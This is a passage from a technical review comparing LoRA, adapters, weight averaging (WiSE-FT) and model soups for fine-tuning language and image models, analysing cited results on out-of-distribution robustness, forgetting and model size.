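Here N is the number of layers, Φₖ is the trained change in layer k, M limits the size of each layer's weights, and L limits how much each layer's activation function can amplify a difference between its inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the number of trained parameters restricts how much a model can adapt. However, the formula depends on the size of the change, not the number of parameters, so a rank-1 update with large entries can have as high a limit as a full update. A small change in output could also help OOD if the original model was already right.

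The robustness argument considers a small change, ε, to the finished model's weights. After full fine-tuning, this changes the loss by about ½εᵀHε, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. PEFT adds another term, ε⊥ · ∇L, where ε⊥ is the part of ε in directions that training held fixed. The slope of the loss, ∇L, needn't be zero in those directions. But reversing ε reverses the sign of this term, so it can lower the loss as easily as raise it. The theorem also doesn't connect changes in the weights to changes in the text.

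Liu and colleagues tested the claim on AdvGLUE and Adversarial SQuAD, which contain examples written or altered to fool models. Each cell gives the score on ordinary examples, then on adversarial ones.

| Model and test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, AdvGLUE | 88.7 / 36.6 | 90.0 / 30.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, AdvGLUE | 91.4 / 55.4 | 92.5 / 54.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 89.9 / 79.2 | 87.0 / 77.3 |
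| RoBERTa-large, Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 92.4 / 83.0 | 90.8 / 81.4 |
| OPT-13B, Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | 78.6 / 67.6 | 79.6 / 67.2 |

Full fine-tuning did better on adversarial examples in every row. On SQuAD, however, the RoBERTa models tuned with LoRA trailed by at least as much on ordinary questions as on adversarial ones, so they had no special weakness on adversarial questions. The OPT result is close to a tie.

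The AdvGLUE result for RoBERTa-base is the best evidence for their claim, since LoRA beat full fine-tuning on ordinary examples but scored 5.7 points lower on adversarial ones. About half of that gap comes from RTE, one of six test sets. Without RTE, the gap falls to 2.9 points for RoBERTa-base and disappears for RoBERTa-large. Even the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored below 50% on all four two-label test sets, so neither method made the model robust to these attacks.

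The published version, *Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 datasets instead of 15 and reaches the same conclusion about adversarial text. Adversarial attacks are a different test from a change of text source, where Nguyen and colleagues' results slightly favor the opposite conclusion. Evidence on altered text is also mixed, since *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by More in which LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning to noise and adversarial changes.

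### Evidence on adapters

Few studies have measured how adapters handle natural distribution shifts in language. Awadalla and colleagues found adapters about as robust as full fine-tuning in question answering, and Li and Liang found that models tuned with adapters described unfamiliar topics well. Both studies date from 2022 or earlier.

Cohen and colleagues trained models with adapters, LoRA and BitFit (which trains only the constant terms in each layer) on clean requests to a bank, then tested them on requests with swapped words. Accuracy fell sharply for all three methods as the training set shrank, by more than 50% in some cases with fewer than 1,000 examples. There are 77 categories of request, so 1,000 examples is about 13 per category, and any method would probably do badly with so few. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the swapped words from the effect of having little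 data.

Cohen and colleagues propose adversarial training as a remedy. For each example, this method shifts the word vectors in the direction that raises the loss most, within a small limit, and trains the model on the shifted version. They report that it helped PEFT much more than full fine-tuning in noisy tests with little training data, and they expect it to help with changes of source, such as from Yelp to Amazon reviews. FreeLB, a similar method, barely improved the performance of fully fine-tuned models on OOD data in the studies by Awadalla, Yuan and their colleagues, so the benefit would need testing on each shift.

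### Learning less and forgetting less

In the best-known study of LoRA and forgetting, Biderman and colleagues (2024) concluded that LoRA "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning. *How Much is Too Much?* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this result. Full fine-tuning often changes the weights by a matrix of much higher rank than LoRA allows, which gives it more room both to learn the new task and to overwrite existing knowledge.

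Liu and colleagues' results fit the first half of that finding. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA 30.0% to 22.9% with LLaMA2-7B and 47.0% to 35.9% with LLaMA2-13B. On writing database queries, the two methods scored within 1.3 points of each other with the same models. These are in-distribution results on models from 2023. They suggest that LoRA's limits matter more when the task requires new skills.

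Which method does better also depends on the amount of training data. In five tests with LLaMA2-7B, LoRA did better on average with fewer than 20 training examples per label, and full fine-tuning did better with more. Going from 5 to 200 examples improved full fine-tuning by 9.05 points and LoRA by 7.08. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts that extra examples help LoRA only in proportion to its share of trained weights, which is well under 1% here. The theory therefore greatly overstates the difference between the two gains.

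Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a difference in the tuned weights that helps to explain LoRA's forgetting. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term takes the part of the input along a direction v, turns it into an output direction u and multiplies it by a strength σ. Matrices tuned with LoRA contained strong new directions unlike those in the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions, and they didn't find them after full fine-tuning.

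A small example shows how a low-rank update can create one. The original matrix stretches four perpendicular directions by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a rank-1 update of strength 5 is added along an equal mixture of the four. The strongest direction of the new matrix has strength 7.7, and its cosine similarity to any of the original directions is at most 0.65, where 1 is an exact match.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers reduced the strengths of these dimensions after training. The models became significantly better at predicting text like their pretraining data and lost very little performance on the new task. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning overall, but when the researchers trained a LoRA model on one task after another, intruder dimensions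 accumulated and the model tended to do worse.

Someone who has already trained a LoRA model could try the same repair without retraining. It has only been shown to reduce forgetting, so they would need to check OOD accuracy on the task separately.

### LoRA on newer models

Rathore and colleagues compared five LoRA ranks, from 8 to 128, with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). All of these scores are in-distribution.

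| Model and dataset | Untuned | LoRA, lowest to highest | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 37.0 | 57.2 to 57.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.7 | 65.4 to 71.1 | 56.3 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 45.5 | 50.8 to 51.9 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 31.2 | 65.5 to 66.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 58.3 | 66.9 to 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 11.3 | 21.2 to 32.1 | 27.7 |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning in 23 of the 30 comparisons. Rathore and colleagues suggest that training few weights keeps the model from overfitting or losing general knowledge. But they used the same learning rate and number of training passes for both methods, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate. A rate that suited LoRA could have damaged the fully fine-tuned models, which could explain Llama's drop of 25 points on mathematics.

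Some of the scores also measure answer format, because a response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected text. Untuned Qwen got 11.3% on medical questions with four options, less than half the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have answered in the wrong format.

The same problem affects the tests on other domains. After LoRA training on medical questions, Llama's accuracy on legal questions rose from 34.3% to 58.2%, but it could have mainly learned how to present a multiple-choice answer. The test closest to a distribution shift trained the models on GSM8K and tested them on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 22.3%, while Qwen's rose from 26.0% to 32.7%. GSM8K asks for worked solutions and MathQA offers multiple choices, so format may again explain part of the change. The cross-domain results include only the untuned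 and LoRA models, so they can't show whether full fine-tuning would have done better or worse.

### Choosing the rank, layers and learning rate

For tasks like those in BOSS, rank 4 or 8 is a reasonable starting point. Going from rank 1 to rank 4 raised Nguyen and colleagues' OOD averages by about three points on toxic comments and inference, while going from 4 to 8 changed no OOD average by much more than a point. It is worth searching a wider range of ranks for tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Qwen's GSM8K accuracy rose from 66.9% at rank 8 to 75.0% at rank 64, then fell to 70.1% at rank 128, although Llama's MMLU accuracy hardly varied with rank.

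There is less evidence on which layers to train. Judging by the number of weights they trained in T5-large, Nguyen and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of its 72 attention blocks, while Rathore and colleagues adapted four per block. Neither group compared different choices on OOD data. Liu and colleagues interpret their bound as showing that changes near the output matter most, but the factor (ML)^(N−k) is larger for later layers only if ML is less than 1. A practical approach is to start with the attention matrices in every layer and add the other large matrices if the model can't learn the task.

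LoRA's learning rate has to be tuned separately, and α also affects the size of the update. If α stays fixed while the rank goes from 8 to 64, the multiplier α/r falls eightfold, so a higher rank may appear useless only because the update is smaller. Rathore and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2.

A LoRA model with too little capacity has a high training loss and a lower in-distribution score than full fine-tuning, even at LoRA's best learning rate. If raising the rank improves both, the rank was too low. If it improves neither, training more layers may help.

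Excess capacity is harder to detect without labelled OOD examples, because the ID score may not change. In question answering, raising SAFT's share of trained weights from 0.025% to 0.1% barely changed the ID score (93.1 to 93.2) but lowered the OOD average from 52.4 to 51.5. An average can also hide some OOD scores rising while others fall, as in the inference results.

The BOSS results give little support for using the smallest setting that learns the task. Choosing the smallest setting within one point of the best ID score would raise SAFT's average OOD lead over full fine-tuning from 1.2 to 1.3 points and lower LoRA's from 0.9 to 0.7.

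## Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models

Weight interpolation begins after training has finished. It takes a fully fine-tuned model and moves every weight part of the way back to its pretrained value:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, θ₁ is the same list after fine-tuning, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after, its value at α = 0.5 is 0.23. On image classifiers, the method has raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by eight points without reducing in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The evidence on language models is more limited, and much of it measures forgetting.

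The procedure has five steps.

1. Fine-tune the model as usual and keep a copy of the pretrained weights.
2. Compute the averaged weights for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Score all eleven models on held-out ID data.
4. Choose α by a rule fixed before looking at any OOD scores.
5. Score the chosen model on the OOD datasets.

As with learning rates, a suitable rule is to take the smallest α whose ID accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. If ID accuracy is 78%, 86%, 90%, 91% and 90.5% at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, this rule selects 0.5. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for searching fashion images, instead reports using the evaluation benchmarks themselves to choose among ten values of α, on the grounds that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. The resulting bias is probably small, but many of the differences between methods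 in the earlier sections are small too.

With LoRA, the averaged matrix is W + αBA. Multiplying both B and A by α would give α²BA, a smaller change than intended. Some papers attach α to the pretrained weights, so copying a value without checking the formula can give the wrong average.

### Why an average of two networks can work

If two models differ only in their heads, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs, because the output is a linear function of the head's weights. The output is not linear in a deep network's other weights, and averaging two deep networks usually produces one that doesn't work. For example, suppose a small sentiment network has one unit that counts positive words and another that counts negative words, and its output is the first count minus the second. A second network with the two units swapped, along with their output weights, gives identical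 answers. In their average, both units count all emotional words equally and the output weights cancel to zero, so the network gives the same answer to every review.

Fine-tuning makes this less likely because the fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained weights, so its units tend to keep the same roles. If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the outputs change almost linearly between θ₀ and θ₁, so the averaged model's outputs are close to the average of the two models' outputs.

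That average can be better than either model when their mistakes differ. On a tweet, the pretrained model might favour the right label by a margin of 3 while the fine-tuned model favours the wrong one by 1, so the average is right. On a product review, the fine-tuned model might be the more confident one. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in image classifiers. The pretrained model was more confident on shifted images, and a classifier with a newly trained head was more confident on images like its training data.

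### WiSE-FT on images

Wortsman and colleagues named the method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and five shifted versions, including one of sketches and one of photos that classifiers often mislabel.

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | Average of five shifts (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
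| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| WiSE-FT, best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on both measures. OOD accuracy rose on all five datasets, by 2.7 points on a close replica of ImageNet and by 14.5 points on the photos that classifiers often get wrong. Using the test scores to choose α would have raised average OOD accuracy by only another half a point, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data.

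Averaging also made the choice of learning rate less important. After ten passes through the data, models trained at rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on the shifted images. Varying α gave trade-offs at least as good as those from varying the learning rate, the training length or a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The only other method that came close was keeping a running average of the weights during training.

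Before fine-tuning, CLIP could already classify ImageNet images well. Averaging in a pretrained model that can't attempt the task adds little accuracy, even if the path between the two models is smooth. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging at α = 0.5 helped on DomainNet, where untuned CLIP is strong, but made results worse on wildlife photos, where it is weak. But Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on wildlife photos even though untuned CLIP scored below 30%. So there is reason to expect less from averaging when the pretrained model is weak, though it can still help.

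All of these results are on images. Wortsman and colleagues expected the method to carry over to language but did not test it there.

### Classifiers with a new head

A BERT-style classifier has no pretrained head to average with the fine-tuned one. One can include the random head from the start of fine-tuning in θ₀, but then the model at α = 0 predicts at chance level, and moving the weights towards it adds noise to the predictions.

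Linear probing is one way around this. One can use the probed model as θ₀, fine-tune all the weights from there, and average the two models. This is LP-FT followed by averaging, and it needs a reasonably good probe. In Tomihari and Sato's sentiment experiment, the RoBERTa probe was less accurate than the fully fine-tuned model on every dataset. Averaging could still help there if the two models made different mistakes, but the probe had no OOD advantage to recover.

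Another option is to average only the weights below the head and then fit a new head to the averaged model's features by logistic regression on the ID training data. A new head is advisable because the fine-tuned one was fitted to different features. A model that writes its label as a word avoids this problem because it has the same output layer before and after fine-tuning. It still needs a prompt with which the untuned model can do the task. T5-large was close to guessing on OOD sentiment before fine-tuning, so it would make a poor θ₀ there.

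One can also average models that have all been fine-tuned already, which leaves the pretrained model out of the average altogether.

### Model soups

A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, usually with different settings. These can be models already trained while searching for a good learning rate. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, recommend a greedy method that ranks the models by accuracy on held-out ID data, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping a model only if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall.

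The greedy recipe selected five of the 72 fine-tuned CLIP models. Averaging their weights gave 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 50.8% on the shifted images, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. Averaging all 72 models gave slightly higher accuracy on the shifted images than the five-model average (51.5%) but lower accuracy on ImageNet (80.0%).

Wortsman and colleagues also made soups of text classifiers, choosing from 32 models for each dataset. The table gives the best single model's score, then the soup's.

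| Model | MRPC, paraphrases | RTE, inference | CoLA, grammar | SST-2, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.3 → 88.3 | 61.0 → 61.7 | 59.1 → 59.1 | 92.5 → 93.0 |
| T5-base | 91.8 → 92.4 | 78.3 → 79.1 | 58.8 → 60.2 | 94.6 → 94.7 |

These are ID scores, so they don't measure OOD accuracy or forgetting. The gains are also small. The 0.7-point gain on RTE is about two of the 277 validation examples. A greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the data used to select it, so selection may account for part of the gain if the same validation examples were used to select the soup and to report its score. Wortsman and colleagues call the language experiments preliminary.

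### When fine-tuned text classifiers don't average well

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why soups may work less well on text. It studied 100 BERT-base models fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues averaged the weights at steps of 0.1 along the line between them and measured the loss of each average on 512 ID examples. A barrier is the amount by which an average's loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses of the two models. For example, if two models have losses of 0.44 and 0.48 and their midpoint has a loss of 0.60, the barrier at the midpoint is 0.14. For each pair, they recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of the line, then grouped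 models with low barriers between them.

The models formed two groups, with 12 in the smaller one. The groups were almost equally accurate on MNLI, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The out-of-distribution test used the HANS pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other. The larger group scored 30.1% on these pairs and the smaller one 9.6%. Both scores are poor, but models in the smaller group relied on shared words almost every time.

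Averages within a group had low ID loss, but averages across the two groups often fell on a loss barrier and had lower ID accuracy. Swapped units, as in the sentiment example above, don't seem to be the cause, because Juneja and colleagues looked for swaps within the models' attention heads and found none. The two groups appear to have learned different ways of doing the task, and a model with their averaged weights does neither well.

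The pattern was weaker on other tasks. Models trained to spot duplicate questions also formed two groups, but their scores differed by only about one point on a test with reordered words. On the grammar task, only one of the 48 models fell outside the main group, and it had the best OOD score.

These experiments tested lines between fine-tuned models, not lines from a fine-tuned model to the pretrained one, so they are direct evidence about soups but only indirect evidence about WiSE-FT. Two fine-tuned models can have a barrier between them even if each has a smooth path back to the pretrained model. Averaging with the pretrained model also involves only one fine-tuned model, so it can't mix strategies learned in different training runs. But if that one run produced a model that relies on shared words, every average that still does the task may rely on them too.

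A barrier would show up in the ID scores from step 3 as a dip in accuracy in the middle of the range. The greedy recipe also helps guard against barriers, because it leaves out models that lower the soup's accuracy. Juneja and colleagues found two other conditions that make clear groups less likely. Models trained with LP-FT had much lower barriers between them, probably because they all started with nearly the same head. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups, and it did better on HANS. The problem may therefore be less common in newer models, which have far more pretraining than BERT or RoBERTa.

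### New languages and new websites

Ninalga (2023), in *Cordyceps@LT-EDI*, averaged the weights of classifiers that detect homophobic and transphobic comments in five languages. He first trained one model on all the languages, then trained a copy of it further on each language, and averaged each copy with the shared model. He tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and chose the one with the best F1 score on held-out ID data. Both models already had trained heads, so the new-head problem didn't arise.

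On the standard test set, the averaged models scored within 0.001 of the better of their two parent models in four languages and 0.004 below it in Hindi. In a second experiment with random splits of the data, the averaged English model scored 0.94, while its parents scored 0.565 and 0.584. Ninalga suggests that averaging made the model robust to a change in how common each label was. But random splits rarely cause such a change, and in Spanish the averaged model did worse than both parents, so this is weak evidence. Both experiments trained and tested on comments from the same source, and neither measured forgetting.

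Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues (2023) tested OOD performance more directly in *AdapterSoup*. They froze GPT-2 small, trained a separate adapter on text from each of 21 websites, and tested averages of the adapters on ten other websites. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

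Untuned GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 27.6 on the new websites. The adapter from the most similar training website lowered it to 24.0, and an average of up to five adapters from similar websites lowered it to 23.1. Averaging all 21 adapters gave 24.3. The benefit was clearest on Yelp, where the single adapter raised perplexity from 36.2 to 44.3 but the average of similar ones lowered it to 34.8. The method needs about 100 passages from a new website to find similar ones, so it doesn't help with text whose source is unknown in advance.

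Chronopoulou and colleagues also trained several adapters on one travel website, Booking.com, and averaged them in threes. The table gives perplexities.

| Model | Booking.com (ID) | Yelp (OOD) | Frontiers (OOD) | Journals (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 29.7 | 36.2 | 22.2 | 24.5 |
| Best adapter on its own | 10.2 | 49.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| Average, learning rate 0.0005 | 10.0 | 47.5 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
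| Average, learning rate 0.001 | 11.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| Average, learning rate 0.007 | 27.7 | 37.7 | 23.3 | 24.8 |

Training on Booking.com made GPT-2 worse on all three other websites, even though its original weights stayed frozen. With a learning rate of 0.001, the averaged model reversed between half and two-thirds of that decline and kept most of the in-distribution gain. With a rate of 0.007, it had learned little about Booking.com. The comparison doesn't include single adapters trained at each rate, so it doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the learning rate.

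Chronopoulou and colleagues suggest that adapters trained at higher learning rates move further from their starting weights and learn more varied features. Averaging also shortens the update. If three updates of equal length are perpendicular to one another, their average is 58% as long as each one. A soup can therefore be closer to the pretrained model than the models averaged to make it, so it is partly a form of WiSE-FT.

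### Recovering abilities lost in preference training

Preference training rewards a chat model for answers that people prefer, but it can make the model forget how to do other tasks. This forgetting is different from a drop in OOD accuracy. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the MedCalc experiments, tested ways to limit it in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Their θ₀ was OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning, and θ₁ was the same model after preference training. Both could already do every task in the test, so the conditions were good for averaging.

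They scored each model's answers with a reward model and measured forgetting on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French–English translation. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, distance penalties, LoRA and training the model to match its earlier outputs. It also beat replaying pretraining data on two of the three kinds of benchmark, even when there was four times as much replayed data as preference data.

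Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without lowering the reward. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change made by preference training, much less than the 0.5 recommended for image classifiers. The best α evidently varies a lot between settings, so it is worth testing the whole range.

They then averaged only some of the layers. Averaging the lowest third and leaving the rest fully trained improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Their explanation uses a simplified classifier in which each of two models relies on n features, n₀ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. When the models' tasks are similar instead of unrelated, the benefit of averaging is larger by

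F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p)√n)

where F is an increasing function. The difference is greatest when the models share no features and zero when they share them all. Lin and colleagues argue that different tasks look more alike in the lower layers, which handle basic properties of words, so averaging should help most there. The formula describes a one-layer classifier, so the experiment is the better evidence.

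They therefore gave each third of the layers its own α, choosing the three values to maximise the reward while keeping their mean fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, this raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups worked slightly less well, probably because the additional settings overfitted the reward.

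### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to Gemma and Qwen models that learn to solve mathematics problems. Fine-tuning tends to make a model's attempts at a problem more similar, so its first answer improves while repeated attempts add less. Averaging an early version from the fine-tuning run with a late one kept the late version's accuracy and restored much of the variety. The early version can already attempt the task in the right format, which an untuned model may not be able to do. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning and reached higher accuracy with less data. The study mainly measures the variety of answers, not forgetting or OOD accuracy in the sense used here.

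Two studies from 2026 measure forgetting and use WiSE-FT as a baseline for a new training method. In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting*, the new method constrains training so that OPT-1.3B keeps its knowledge while learning from Wikipedia text. At equal forgetting, the method's loss was only 0.006 to 0.008 nats lower than WiSE-FT's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three training runs. Both methods changed only one weight matrix in each layer.

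The other study, *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), trained a Qwen video-search model to take account of time. Its method combines a different training objective with a penalty that keeps outputs close to the original model's. At equal general search accuracy, averaging an ordinarily trained model with the original did worse than this method on most tests, both with LoRA and when training all the weights. Training with the new objective alone and then averaging gave about the same result as the full method. Averaging could therefore replace the penalty, but it could not make up for a weaker training objective.

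*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) reports a clear negative result in Turkish speech recognition. Errors on the main held-out test rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original model, so the fully fine-tuned version was best. The researchers also averaged two fine-tuned models and used a different collection of recordings as the OOD test. The averaged model's word error rate there was 8.71%, which was between the two models' rates of 7.95% and 9.18% and slightly worse than their average.

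Averaging moves every weight the same proportion of the way back to its pretrained value. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) proposes restoring only some weights to their pretrained values. The method selects these weights by their likely effect on both forgetting and the new task, because restoring too few leaves most of the forgetting in place and restoring too many harms performance on the new task.

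None of these newer studies tests whether averaging with the pretrained model improves a text classifier's accuracy on OOD data. Someone with a fully fine-tuned classifier can run that test without any further training.

### Averaging weights or averaging outputs

The alternative to averaging the weights is to run both models on every input and average their scores for each label. This doubles the computation. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, so two take 28. A model with averaged weights needs the same memory and time as one of the original models, however many were averaged.

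Averaging outputs often gives slightly better ID results than averaging weights. In the image experiments with 72 models, it scored 81.2% ID and 50.8% OOD, while the greedy soup scored 81.0% and 50.8%. With the Booking.com adapters, combining outputs gave an ID perplexity of 9.2, compared with 10.0 for the best average of weights. It was also better on two of the three OOD websites and almost equal on Yelp. Averaging outputs also improves calibration, whereas soups of image classifiers did not.

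In their soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference in loss between the two approaches:

L_weights − L_outputs ≈ ½α(1 − α) × [−L″(α) + β²D]

L″(α) is the curvature of the averaged model's loss along the line between the two models. D measures how much the models' scores differ, giving more weight to inputs where the averaged model's predictions are uncertain, and β is a scaling factor for calibration. Where the loss curve is bowl-shaped, L″ is positive and favours averaging the weights. At the top of a barrier, L″ is negative, so both terms favour averaging the outputs.

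Averaging outputs is therefore a sensible fallback when the ID scores dip in the middle of the range. It also works for a classifier with a new head, since it only requires a probability for each label, which we can get from the pretrained model with a prompt.

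## Whether larger models lose less

Larger models usually do better on unfamiliar text, but full fine-tuning could still hurt them there as much as it hurts smaller ones. Suppose a small model scores 60% out of distribution after full fine-tuning and 62% after LoRA, while a large one scores 70% and 75%. The large model does better with either method, but it scores five points lower with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, while the small one scores only two points lower.

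The higher accuracy of larger models doesn't show whether full fine-tuning harms them less, or whether the advantage of methods that freeze most weights grows or shrinks with size. There is little evidence on either question for out-of-distribution accuracy. Awadalla and colleagues found no strong link between size and effective robustness in fully fine-tuned question-answering models, and the most direct comparison of methods covers only two model sizes. More studies have examined how size affects forgetting, but their results conflict.

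### LoRA and sparse updates at two sizes

Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of their five language comparisons with T5-3B, which has 2.85 billion weights, almost four times as many as T5-large. The table gives average out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, with the lead over full fine-tuning in brackets. The scores for LoRA and for SAFT, their sparse method, come from the setting with the best in-distribution (ID) score.

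| Task | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | T5-large | 56.2 | 57.7 (+1.6) | 58.1 (+1.9) |
| Sentiment | T5-3B | 58.9 | 60.3 (+1.4) | 60.8 (+1.9) |
| Toxic comments | T5-large | 65.2 | 64.6 (−0.6) | 66.1 (+0.9) |
| Toxic comments | T5-3B | 66.3 | 67.9 (+1.6) | 66.0 (−0.3) |
| Question answering | T5-large | 50.9 | 52.0 (+1.1) | 51.5 (+0.7) |
| Question answering | T5-3B | 49.7 | 49.2 (−0.5) | 48.5 (−1.2) |

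The paper reports a toxicity average of 67.2 for the fully fine-tuned T5-3B, but that average excludes AdvCivil, the set of altered comments. The table's average of 66.3 includes it.

LoRA's average lead over the three tasks hardly changed with model size (0.7 points with T5-large and 0.8 with T5-3B), while SAFT's fell from 1.2 points to 0.2. That fall disappears if one picks the setting with the best OOD score for each task, which gives SAFT a lead of 1.7 points at both sizes.

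Individual datasets account for much of the change. On SearchQA, every method did worse with the larger model, and full fine-tuning fell from 38.3 to 26.6. Without SearchQA, LoRA and SAFT would both beat full fine-tuning in question answering at both sizes, by slightly more with T5-3B. On toxic comments, LoRA's improvement came from AdvCivil, where its lead over full fine-tuning grew from 4.9 to 10.6 points. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on the other two toxicity datasets at both sizes.

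Full fine-tuning raised T5-3B's average out-of-distribution scores by 24 points on sentiment, 13 on toxic comments and 32 on question answering. These gains are one to five points larger than T5-large's, partly because T5-3B scored lower than T5-large on all three tasks before fine-tuning.

Two model sizes, with one fully fine-tuned result per task at each, are too few to establish a trend. But older results suggest that the disadvantage of leaving the weights unchanged shrinks as models grow. Prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning on ID accuracy at 11 billion weights, and in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning no longer did better OOD than in-context learning at 30 billion.

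### More forgetting from 1 to 7 billion weights

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger models forgot more. They trained several sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five rounds of testing.

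| BLOOMZ size | Knowledge, before → after | Forgetting | Reading, before → after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% |

The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Every model ended close to that level, and the largest fell furthest because it started highest. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation.

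The reading questions also have four options, but the models stayed above chance on them. The BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion weights lost 81% of its initial advantage over guessing, while the one with 7.1 billion lost 66%. But in mT0, a related family built on T5's design, the share lost rose from 55% at 1.2 billion weights to 66% at 3.7 billion, so measuring the loss this way doesn't reverse the trend in every model family.

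A larger model can forget more than a smaller one and still perform better. On reasoning, the 7.1-billion-parameter model fell from 59.2 to 49.2, which is still above the 47.4 that the 1.1-billion-parameter model scored before any of this training.

Earlier training mattered at least as much as size. By the same measure, LLaMA-7B lost 34.6% of its knowledge score, while Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after general instruction tuning, lost 18.1%. That difference is nearly twice the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

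### Less forgetting from 41 million to 1.3 billion weights

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found the opposite trend in smaller models. They pretrained five models with GPT-2's design, then fully fine-tuned each one on text from 12 sources, including scientific papers, emails and program code. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text from the new source was lowest, and measured forgetting as the increase in loss on pretraining text. The increase was close to

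A × D^β / N^α + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and the other quantities are constants fitted separately for each source. The exponent α was between 0.32 and 0.81, so making a model ten times larger would shrink the part that depends on size by 52% to 85%.

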